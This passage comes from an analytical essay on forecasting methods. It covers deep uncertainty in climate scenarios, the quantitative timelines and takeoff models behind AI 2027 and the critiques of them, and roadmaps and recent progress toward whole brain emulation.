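Nakićenović and three co-authors later developed the case further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They described "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. They warned that decision-makers tend to treat a written probability distribution as a fact about the future. Their alternative starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it would do badly. Suppose a flood wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage. It is worth building if the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Experts who put that chance at 15% and 60% can agree to build it without settling on one number.

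This is a strong argument when a cheap precaution works in many futures. It is weaker when experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, because the decision then depends on the probability. Lempert and colleagues accepted that ordinary probabilities work well for problems with clear limits. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005) pointed out in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* that a standard probability distribution assumes that someone has listed all the possible outcomes in advance. An AI forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", like the 70% in the fork above, but can't easily say how large it should be.

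In *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) used 750 runs of an energy model to estimate probability ranges within each storyline, but did not assign probabilities to the storylines themselves. Economic growth, for example, is easier to estimate if one assumes that globalisation continues. An AI forecaster could similarly estimate how fast research would go if AI automated coding in 2028, without estimating how likely that automation is. Schenk and Lensink preferred words to numbers, and suggested that critics would have complained less about the B1 scenario if the IPCC had labelled the scenario's growth in poorer countries "extremely optimistic".

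*Global-Change Scenarios* found that probabilities are most justified when a scenario mainly projects one or a few quantities, and least justified when it is a complex narrative. But it found that explicit probabilities become more useful as the audience grows, because a large and varied audience can't question the authors. *AI 2027* is a complex narrative with a very large audience. A percentage for the whole story would make little sense, but its authors can reasonably give one for the date of a milestone or for a broad claim such as "the leading AIs will be misaligned".

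### What can be right when the details are wrong

Someone who reads a story as describing a range of similar futures may be tempted to widen that range afterwards to include whatever happened. To prevent this, forecasters and critics need to agree beforehand on what would count as a match. A story can then be right about important things even if nearly all its details are wrong.

One of these is the order of events. Five events can happen in 120 different orders, so a random guess would get the whole order right less than 1% of the time. A correct order is less impressive when the definitions of the events fix it, as they do for the four main milestones in *AI 2027*. But a forecast can still have the order right if every event happens three years late.

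A story can also be right about mechanisms, or why one event leads to another. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model because it has too little computing power to keep up. If another country stole a different company's model for the same reason, the story's names and date would be wrong, but a company that had improved its security because of the story would have prepared for the right problem. People can test some mechanisms long before the story's ending would occur. If AI is going to speed up AI research enormously, researchers should be able to measure a smaller speed-up first.

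A story can also get the rough pace right. If events that take 12 months in the story take 18 months in reality, real progress is two-thirds as fast as in the story. A reader can use that ratio to correct many dates at once if the delay is fairly even, but it may not be. The pace in *AI 2027* depends on AI-driven research from 2027 onwards, so a pace measured in the early chapters is a poor guide to the dates in the later ones.

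## Models that put dates on the milestones

The *AI 2027* team published two quantitative models alongside the story. One estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, the story's first milestone. The other estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The team mostly built the models after writing the story, but unlike the story, the models let readers inspect each assumption and rerun the calculations with their own numbers.

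For an AI to count as a superhuman coder in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. The agents must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but they don't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, both of which assume no catastrophe, supply problem or deliberate slowdown.

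### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler method starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gave software tasks to AIs and timed skilled people on the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled person if the AI is to complete it 80% of the time. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

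They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, and their estimates differed widely. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland thought the real work of an AI company might require about six months, but raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks differ from that work and the people it timed differ from the best engineers. Lifland's 80% range for this input ran from one month to 1,200 years.

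Jurkovic's target is about 250 hours, based on a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes ten doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 45 months.

Both forecasters also gave a large weight (45% for Lifland, 40% for Jurkovic) to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. On this curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months:

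| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months each | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

The very large disagreement about the target makes a difference of only eight months if the doublings keep getting shorter, but more than two years if they don't.

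The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they have released. It also assumes that AI will speed up AI research along the way, which has a much larger effect. Lifland's 73 months would put the superhuman coder in about mid-2031 without this speedup, but the team later calculated that the same median settings gave September 2028 when it was included.

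To get a spread of dates, Lifland and Jurkovic ran the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. Both medians fell in 2027. The 80% ranges were 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which splits the forecast into stages. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. The forecasters first estimated when AI would score 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could score in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got 2026. Each forecaster then replaced that date with their own estimate, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

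An AI with that score can still only be relied on for small, self-contained problems where a program scores each attempt. The rest of the method is a list of the ways in which a job at an AI company is harder. For each one, the forecasters estimated how many months of progress it would take to close the gap at the pace of 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, made its own estimates for the same list:

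| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks that take people about a month | 18 months | 12.7 months |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 months | 11 months |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 months | 18.3 months |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 months | 2 months |
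| Specialization | Work on the company's actual projects | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, at 30 times the speed | 6.9 months | 13.5 months |
| Anything else | Whatever the forecasters failed to think of | 5.5 months | 14.7 months |

The columns add up to about 43 and 75 months, although medians don't strictly add. The model then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland's median date was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

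The largest disagreement is about feedback. FutureSearch noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times, so the agents' performance might drop much more without a score to check. Lifland expected an AI that could finish month-long projects to have already learned to cope with poor feedback. Lifland calculated a range for this gap by multiplying three guesses with the help of o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland thought seemed roughly right and used.

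FutureSearch's forecasters added about another year for things outside the model, as they explain in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast*. Governments might intervene, a leading company might suffer a setback such as losing a lawsuit, and companies might not make a superhuman coder their first priority.

### Turning a century of research into a year

The second model, in *Takeoff Forecast*, covers the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long humans would need to reach it without AI help or additional computing power for training. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

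For example, humans alone would need an estimated 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher. The first of these AIs would make algorithmic research 25 times faster, and the second would make it 250 times faster. The same work would take nine months at a constant 25 times the human speed, or four weeks at a constant 250. The step would take somewhere between the two, because the multiplier would rise during the work.

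Kokotajlo and Lifland made it climb exponentially. If *p* is the share of the work already done, the multiplier is 25 × 10ᵖ. It is 25 at the start, 79 at the halfway point and 250 at the end. Adding up the time for every small piece of the work gives

19/25 × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.76 × 0.39 ≈ 0.30 years,

or a little under four months, which matches the published median. The same formula comes close to their results for the other two steps:

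| Step | Time for humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The human-only times add up to 118 years. The model shortens this to about nine months if one adds the medians, or about a year in the full simulation, where long delays pull the total up. The 80% range for the middle step alone runs from two weeks to 56 years.

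The 19 years depend heavily on an earlier guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take a total of 10 years' worth of human research, and that matching the best researcher would take 5 more, increasing the total stock of research by half, from 10 to 15. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, to 22.5 and then to 33.75, which takes another 18.75 years of research. If the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the stock would double from 10 to 20, and two more doublings would bring it to 80, which would take 60 years of research instead of 19.

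The multipliers are guesses too. To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research, the forecasters first listed the ways it could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and multiplied the effects together. This gave 417, which felt too high to them. Two other estimates, which relied partly on small surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they chose 25. To get from 25 to 250, they used a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. Two improvements of that size multiply to about ten, which takes 25 to roughly 250.

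*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, points out that the forecast relies on these multipliers to get through well over a century of human work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how slow steps limit a whole process. If collecting data from people takes 10% of research time and AI can't shorten it, research can't go more than ten times faster, however fast everything else becomes.

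Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this objection treats research as a fixed list of tasks. An AI that chose experiments twice as valuable would need only half as many, so the slow steps would come up less often. This answers the simple version of the objection well, but it means the takeoff depends mostly on how far AI can surpass people at choosing experiments, and eight people's opinions about their colleagues are weak evidence for that.

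### What titotal found

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The AI Futures Project team replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The faster curve was one of the main things titotal criticized. It reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever today's time horizon is. If AI in early 2025 could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach Lifland's ten-year target on this curve only eight months later. Most of the forecast's result therefore comes from the choice of curve, and little from what AI can do now.

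The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time. The difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that the starting horizon and initial doubling time aren't independent, which the original write-up had not made clear.

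The team defended the curve itself with two arguments. The first, which METR's researchers had already made, is that some future AI will presumably beat people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. The second is that long projects mostly require planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that can do these well enough for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year project, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialist knowledge.

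The first argument is convincing about the end of the curve but gives little indication of when the curve bends. Growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the AI surpasses people at everything, too late for the bend to bring the date forward much. The team accepted that this was possible but thought a gradual bend more likely, and said it should have given the faster curve more than a 45% chance. Lifland also estimated how much easier later doublings are, without first checking what the estimates would imply for the model. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last for tasks lasting between hours and weeks, and about 30% less for tasks lasting between weeks and years. By Lifland's own estimates, the model's 10% reduction was therefore too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

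titotal also ran the model backwards, and found that it implied AI had once made research slower than no AI at all. This exposed a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's settings, by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. It had to fill in the values between. Lifland had meant to interpolate the benefit, which is the multiplier minus 1, so that it would rise from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later.

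Another mistake was in a graph of a rising curve, with dots for real AI models, that the team had put on the *AI 2027* website and shared on social media. titotal noticed that the curve didn't come from the timelines model. The team conceded this, and later discovered that it hadn't drawn the curve it intended. Each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, which made the curve too high in 2025.

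Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had both mentioned new METR results as fitting the graph. The team pointed out that a typical run of the real model was lower than the graph's curve in 2025, so the same results would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines. That may be true, but people who compared the results with the curve were mistaken in thinking that this tested the model.

The team paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Addressing the problems they raised and making a few smaller improvements moved the time-horizon model's median, using Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest change, which accounted for 13 months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software tends to take more research than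 the last.

This 27-month shift came from repairing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. It supports titotal's wider complaint that the model looked more solid than it was. titotal had also shown that several different curves fit METR's few data points about equally well but give very different dates, and the team agreed.

They still disagreed about what to do with such a model. titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support. The team replied that some decisions depend on the date even when no one has a good model of it. Someone who spends years in law school is betting that human lawyers will still have work afterwards, even if they never estimate the chance. I think a flawed model can still help such a person if they treat its output as a reason to consider early dates, not as a date to plan around.

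### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced both models with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines training compute with software quality. If better algorithms produce an equally capable AI with a tenth of the operations, effective compute has grown tenfold without any new chips.

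The first stage ends with the automated coder, which has weaker speed and cost requirements than the superhuman coder. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, but as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. Time horizons therefore grow more slowly if investment or chip production slows down, and faster if AI starts to speed up software research.

The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all of AI research. This stage is quick if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automatic, and slow if the company has far more code than chips to run experiments on.

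In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. New ideas get harder to find, which slows research, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If the AI's improvement outweighs the growing difficulty, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before.

The April 2025 takeoff model assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if better taste were the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take less than three years in the old model and more than seven in the new one. Growing computing power makes the new model's takeoff faster than this, and in 38% of its simulations better taste alone is enough to make the doublings speed up.

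The new model also put the superhuman coder much later, in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings, compared with January 2027 in the old time-horizon model with the faster curve. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year change to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because of the bug and partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, counting the computing power needed for experiments, and a set of revised estimates each added about a year. Of the year from revised estimates, 0.6 years came from slower progress in METR's 80% time horizons than the team had expected, so most of the five-year change again came from the modelling.

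The forecast still depended heavily on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, changing to a constant doubling time moved the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2029 to 2034. A faster constant doubling time of about four months, as in recent data, brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, partly because nobody knew whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or a hundred years. METR's tests were also getting exponentially more expensive as the tasks got longer. Kokotajlo said it would be much better to extend a trend in how much AI helps programmers, if somebody had the data.

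### Adding coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the team thought it had enough data to try this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the model three alternative anchors. An anchor is a measurable quantity that rises as AI improves and can be used to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder will need.

METR's time horizon was still one anchor. The other was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The team preferred coding uplift because its value at the milestone is easier to guess. Forecasters had disagreed by a factor of about 80 over the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, but an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers should obviously make programming many times faster.

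The third anchor was the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than for research. The team had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

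Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three anchors gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is encouraging, but less so than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and the same projection of effective compute turns each one into a date. The team admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it mostly tried not to look at the results first.

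### Working the uplift model by hand

The team also published a version of the uplift forecast simple enough to work out on paper. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the benefit is the uplift minus 1. The simple model assumes this benefit doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone. The benefit (the uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

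Halving or doubling each number in turn shows how sensitive the date is (for today's uplift, it is the benefit that halves or doubles):

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.5 today | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift is 3 today | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
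| Milestone needs an uplift of 40 | 5.3 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Benefit doubles every 2.5 months | 4.2 | 11 | July 2027 |
| Benefit doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |

The doubling time matters most in this table because it multiplies the whole wait. Changing either of the other two inputs by a factor of two adds or removes only about one doubling. Uncertainty about the target therefore matters less here than it did for time horizons on a constant trend, where the two forecasters' targets were more than six doublings apart.

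But today's uplift is uncertain by much more than a factor of two. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was 4. The simple model gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 if it starts from 4. The published evidence on today's uplift therefore allows forecasts two and a half years apart, even when the other two numbers are the same.

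The doubling time came largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25, then an uplift of 4 seven months later. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model at the time of the later survey, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months out of respect for other researchers who thought the trend was slower.

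Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, and an earlier METR study had found that programmers do. Kokotajlo answered that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the trend. If staff always reported twice the true benefit, the true benefit would still have grown twelvefold. The trend would be wrong if the exaggeration had grown, for example because staff had become more enthusiastic about their company's newest model. Surveys can't settle whether this happened, but repeated experiments that timed programmers with and without AI could.

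In the full model, unlike this simple one, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding, and the growth of effective compute changes with the supply of chips, researchers and AI help. The full model's median uplift for an automated coder is 32, compared with 20 in the simple model. Changing only that number in the simple model would add less than four months.

### What a model adds to a story

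The uplift model gives dated figures that people can check long before the milestone is due. If uplift was 2 in August 2026 and the benefit doubles every five months, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If programmers are still twice as fast in the summer of 2027, something in the forecast is wrong.

A model also makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who finds *AI 2027* too fast may doubt that coding will be automated soon, or may accept that and doubt that AI will acquire research taste. These doubts are hard to separate in the story, but they concern different numbers in the model, so a sceptic can change one without changing the other.

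Many of those numbers are still judgements. METR can measure today's time horizon, and researchers can measure today's uplift, at least roughly, but nobody can yet measure how much an AI better than every human researcher would speed up research, or how quickly ideas will run out once AIs are producing them. The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved its median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 the three authors, using the same model, reached medians between November 2027 and January 2030.

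The August update also made clear that these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The models can help to date the arrival of Agent-3 or Agent-4, but they do not include events such as the theft of model weights, the leaked memo or the committee vote. The order of the political events in *AI 2027* and the choice between its endings still depend on the writers' judgement.

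## Roadmaps and arrival dates for brain emulation

People who forecast brain emulation have one advantage over AI forecasters, which is that a working example of the finished product already exists. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, thought this gave the project a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It lists the capabilities engineers would need and estimates when computers will be powerful enough, rather than telling a story.

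### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

The roadmap divides brain emulation into three capabilities. Scanning means preserving a dead brain, slicing it and imaging the slices finely enough to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Interpretation means tracing the neurons through the images and working out how each part behaves. Simulation means running the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings.

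Sandberg and Bostrom argued that copying a brain requires only a list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. This works only if brains have what they called scale separation, a level below which the finer details stop mattering. Someone who emulates an old computer, for example, has to reproduce its bits but not the currents in its wires. If brains have no such level, every practical model will leave out something that affects behaviour.

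They described eleven levels of detail, the last of which is quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people put the necessary level between 4 and 6. The table gives the earliest year in which a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time at some of these levels:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
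| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states they are in | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The amount of computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the slow trend, which comes from ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the fast trend, which comes from supercomputers. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, so it arrives about 26 years later on the slow trend and 15 years later on the fast one. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings a level's arrival forward by about 19 years on the slow trend and 11 years on the fast one.

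A disagreement about biology can therefore move the date by decades. Going from level 4 to level 6, both of which workshop participants took seriously, adds 45 years on the slow trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slow trend, even a billion-dollar computer would only just meet that date, in 2049.

### How to tell whether an emulation works

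The roadmap also sets out success criteria in ascending order. The first is a database of the brain's parts, which comes before any emulation. A model must then produce basic activity like that of a real brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness, and at the next level show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An emulation of an individual must resemble the original brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, people should be able to recognise it from the emulation.

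The highest criteria for a brain emulation are doing a person's job, being conscious and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these aside as too hard to test.

They expected researchers to emulate a tiny worm first, then an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. They also proposed a good test for the early steps, which was to train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers the training.

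### Waiting for the slowest technology

The 2008 dates cover only computers. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg added the other two capabilities and ran the forecast 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic later used a similar method for the superhuman coder.

Each run sets a level of detail around level 5, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing, which together give the date when the hardware is ready. Serious work on scanning begins sometime in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about another ten years. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model begins at the same time, but Sandberg gave its duration a much wider spread because nobody can predict how long an open scientific problem will take. Emulation arrives when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience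 are all ready.

This rule makes the predicted date later. If each technology had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, there would be only a one-in-eight chance that all three were ready by then.

In Sandberg's main version, the price of computing eventually stops falling. The paper also tries an older set of price data, and a version in which the price falls exponentially forever:

| Version | Median arrival, if emulation arrives | Middle half of the dates | Runs in which the hardware is never good enough |
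|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Older price data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Endless exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The medians cover only the runs that succeed, so they are not the dates by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving. In the main version, 80% of runs succeed, half of them by 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40%. The older data give a median five years earlier, but more than half of those runs never succeed. The chance by 2059 is therefore about 25%, and it stays below 50% for any later date.

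Surprisingly, removing the limit on computing delays the median by half a century. This is because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing misses the speed-up after 2000, so it rises more slowly over the relevant decades. As in the AI models, much of the result depends on the choice of curve. Sandberg warned readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since the model largely combines his own guesses.

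The model is more useful for thinking about which technology will come last. Hardware was last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware is last, people get plenty of warning, because emulated mice will be running years before anyone can afford an emulated human. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which the field seemed stuck. Computing would have become cheap by then, so thousands of copies or more might immediately follow the first success, which matters for Robin Hanson's scenario of a society of emulations.

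### The roadmap after seventeen years

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed the progress since the roadmap. They counted a brain as whole if a model or recording included at least 90% of its neurons. The table also uses figures from the companion essay by the project's leader, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026):

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recording of living neurons | Best models |
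|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half, for minutes | Crawling and simple responses |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch each signal | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
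| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples from patients | Full size, but with guessed wiring |

The size of the human model in the last row proves little on its own. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of the brain's speed. But they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

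In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. No one has yet built a complete emulation of even the worm C. elegans, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. Computing power can't be the reason, because according to Schons a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, enough for six worms.

The roadmap named computing power and funding for scanning as the factors most likely to slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues instead found that models are "severely data-constrained". A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs data on how strongly each connection acts and how each neuron responds. Researchers usually have to set these values using recordings of living brains, and they rarely have both a recording and a map from the same animal.

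Computers still limit the simulation of large brains, mostly because they can't store and move data fast enough. Schons estimates that even a very simple human model would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On the roadmap's fast trend, $1 million should have been enough for such a model by 2019.

Critics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. Schons replies that the worm is unusually difficult to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. This reasonably explains the delay, but it also means that a finished map doesn't help much in predicting when an emulation will follow. In Sandberg's model, the worm is a case in which neuroscience comes last.

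### Inferring activity from wiring

Recording neural activity gets harder as brains get bigger. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human. The best optical methods manage about 20 million, 1/700 of the rate needed for a mouse. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record activity as it happens. Light also doesn't reach deep into living tissue, and electrodes damage whatever they pass through.

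Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before full recordings do. They plan to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, learn how structure determines activity, and apply what they learn to larger brains.

Some evidence suggests that wiring alone won't be enough. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the rest responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed how much function a scan can reveal as one of their main uncertainties. That question is still open, and it matters more now that recording activity across a mammal's whole brain looks infeasible for the foreseeable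 future.

### What it costs to map a neuron

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. To map a brain for roughly $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

The cost took almost 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, or nearly 18 years for each tenfold drop. At that rate, it would reach one cent in the 2090s. Mapping a human brain before 2050 therefore requires either a far larger budget or much faster progress than in the past.

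Most of the expense comes from proofreading, in which people correct errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images. The latest fly map had 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). That is about half an hour per neuron. A mouse neuron is much bigger and can take 40 hours. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

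Google's PATHFINDER software cuts this work by a factor of about 80, which would still leave some 17,500 person-years. The nonprofit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. Schons expects researchers to automate almost all proofreading soon, and the estimates for mice depend on that automation.

### The flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming itself, controlled by a model with 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the accuracy of the fly's behaviour at 91%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the field has no standard test. The connections in the model never change, so the fly can't learn or remember anything and would fail the roadmap's test with the trained animal.

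In September the journal *Cell* published the male fly map, which includes the nerve cord that controls the body as well as the brain. Within days, hobbyists had connected models based on it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind some of these demonstrations and explained that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track, couldn't play any others, and made little use of what it saw.

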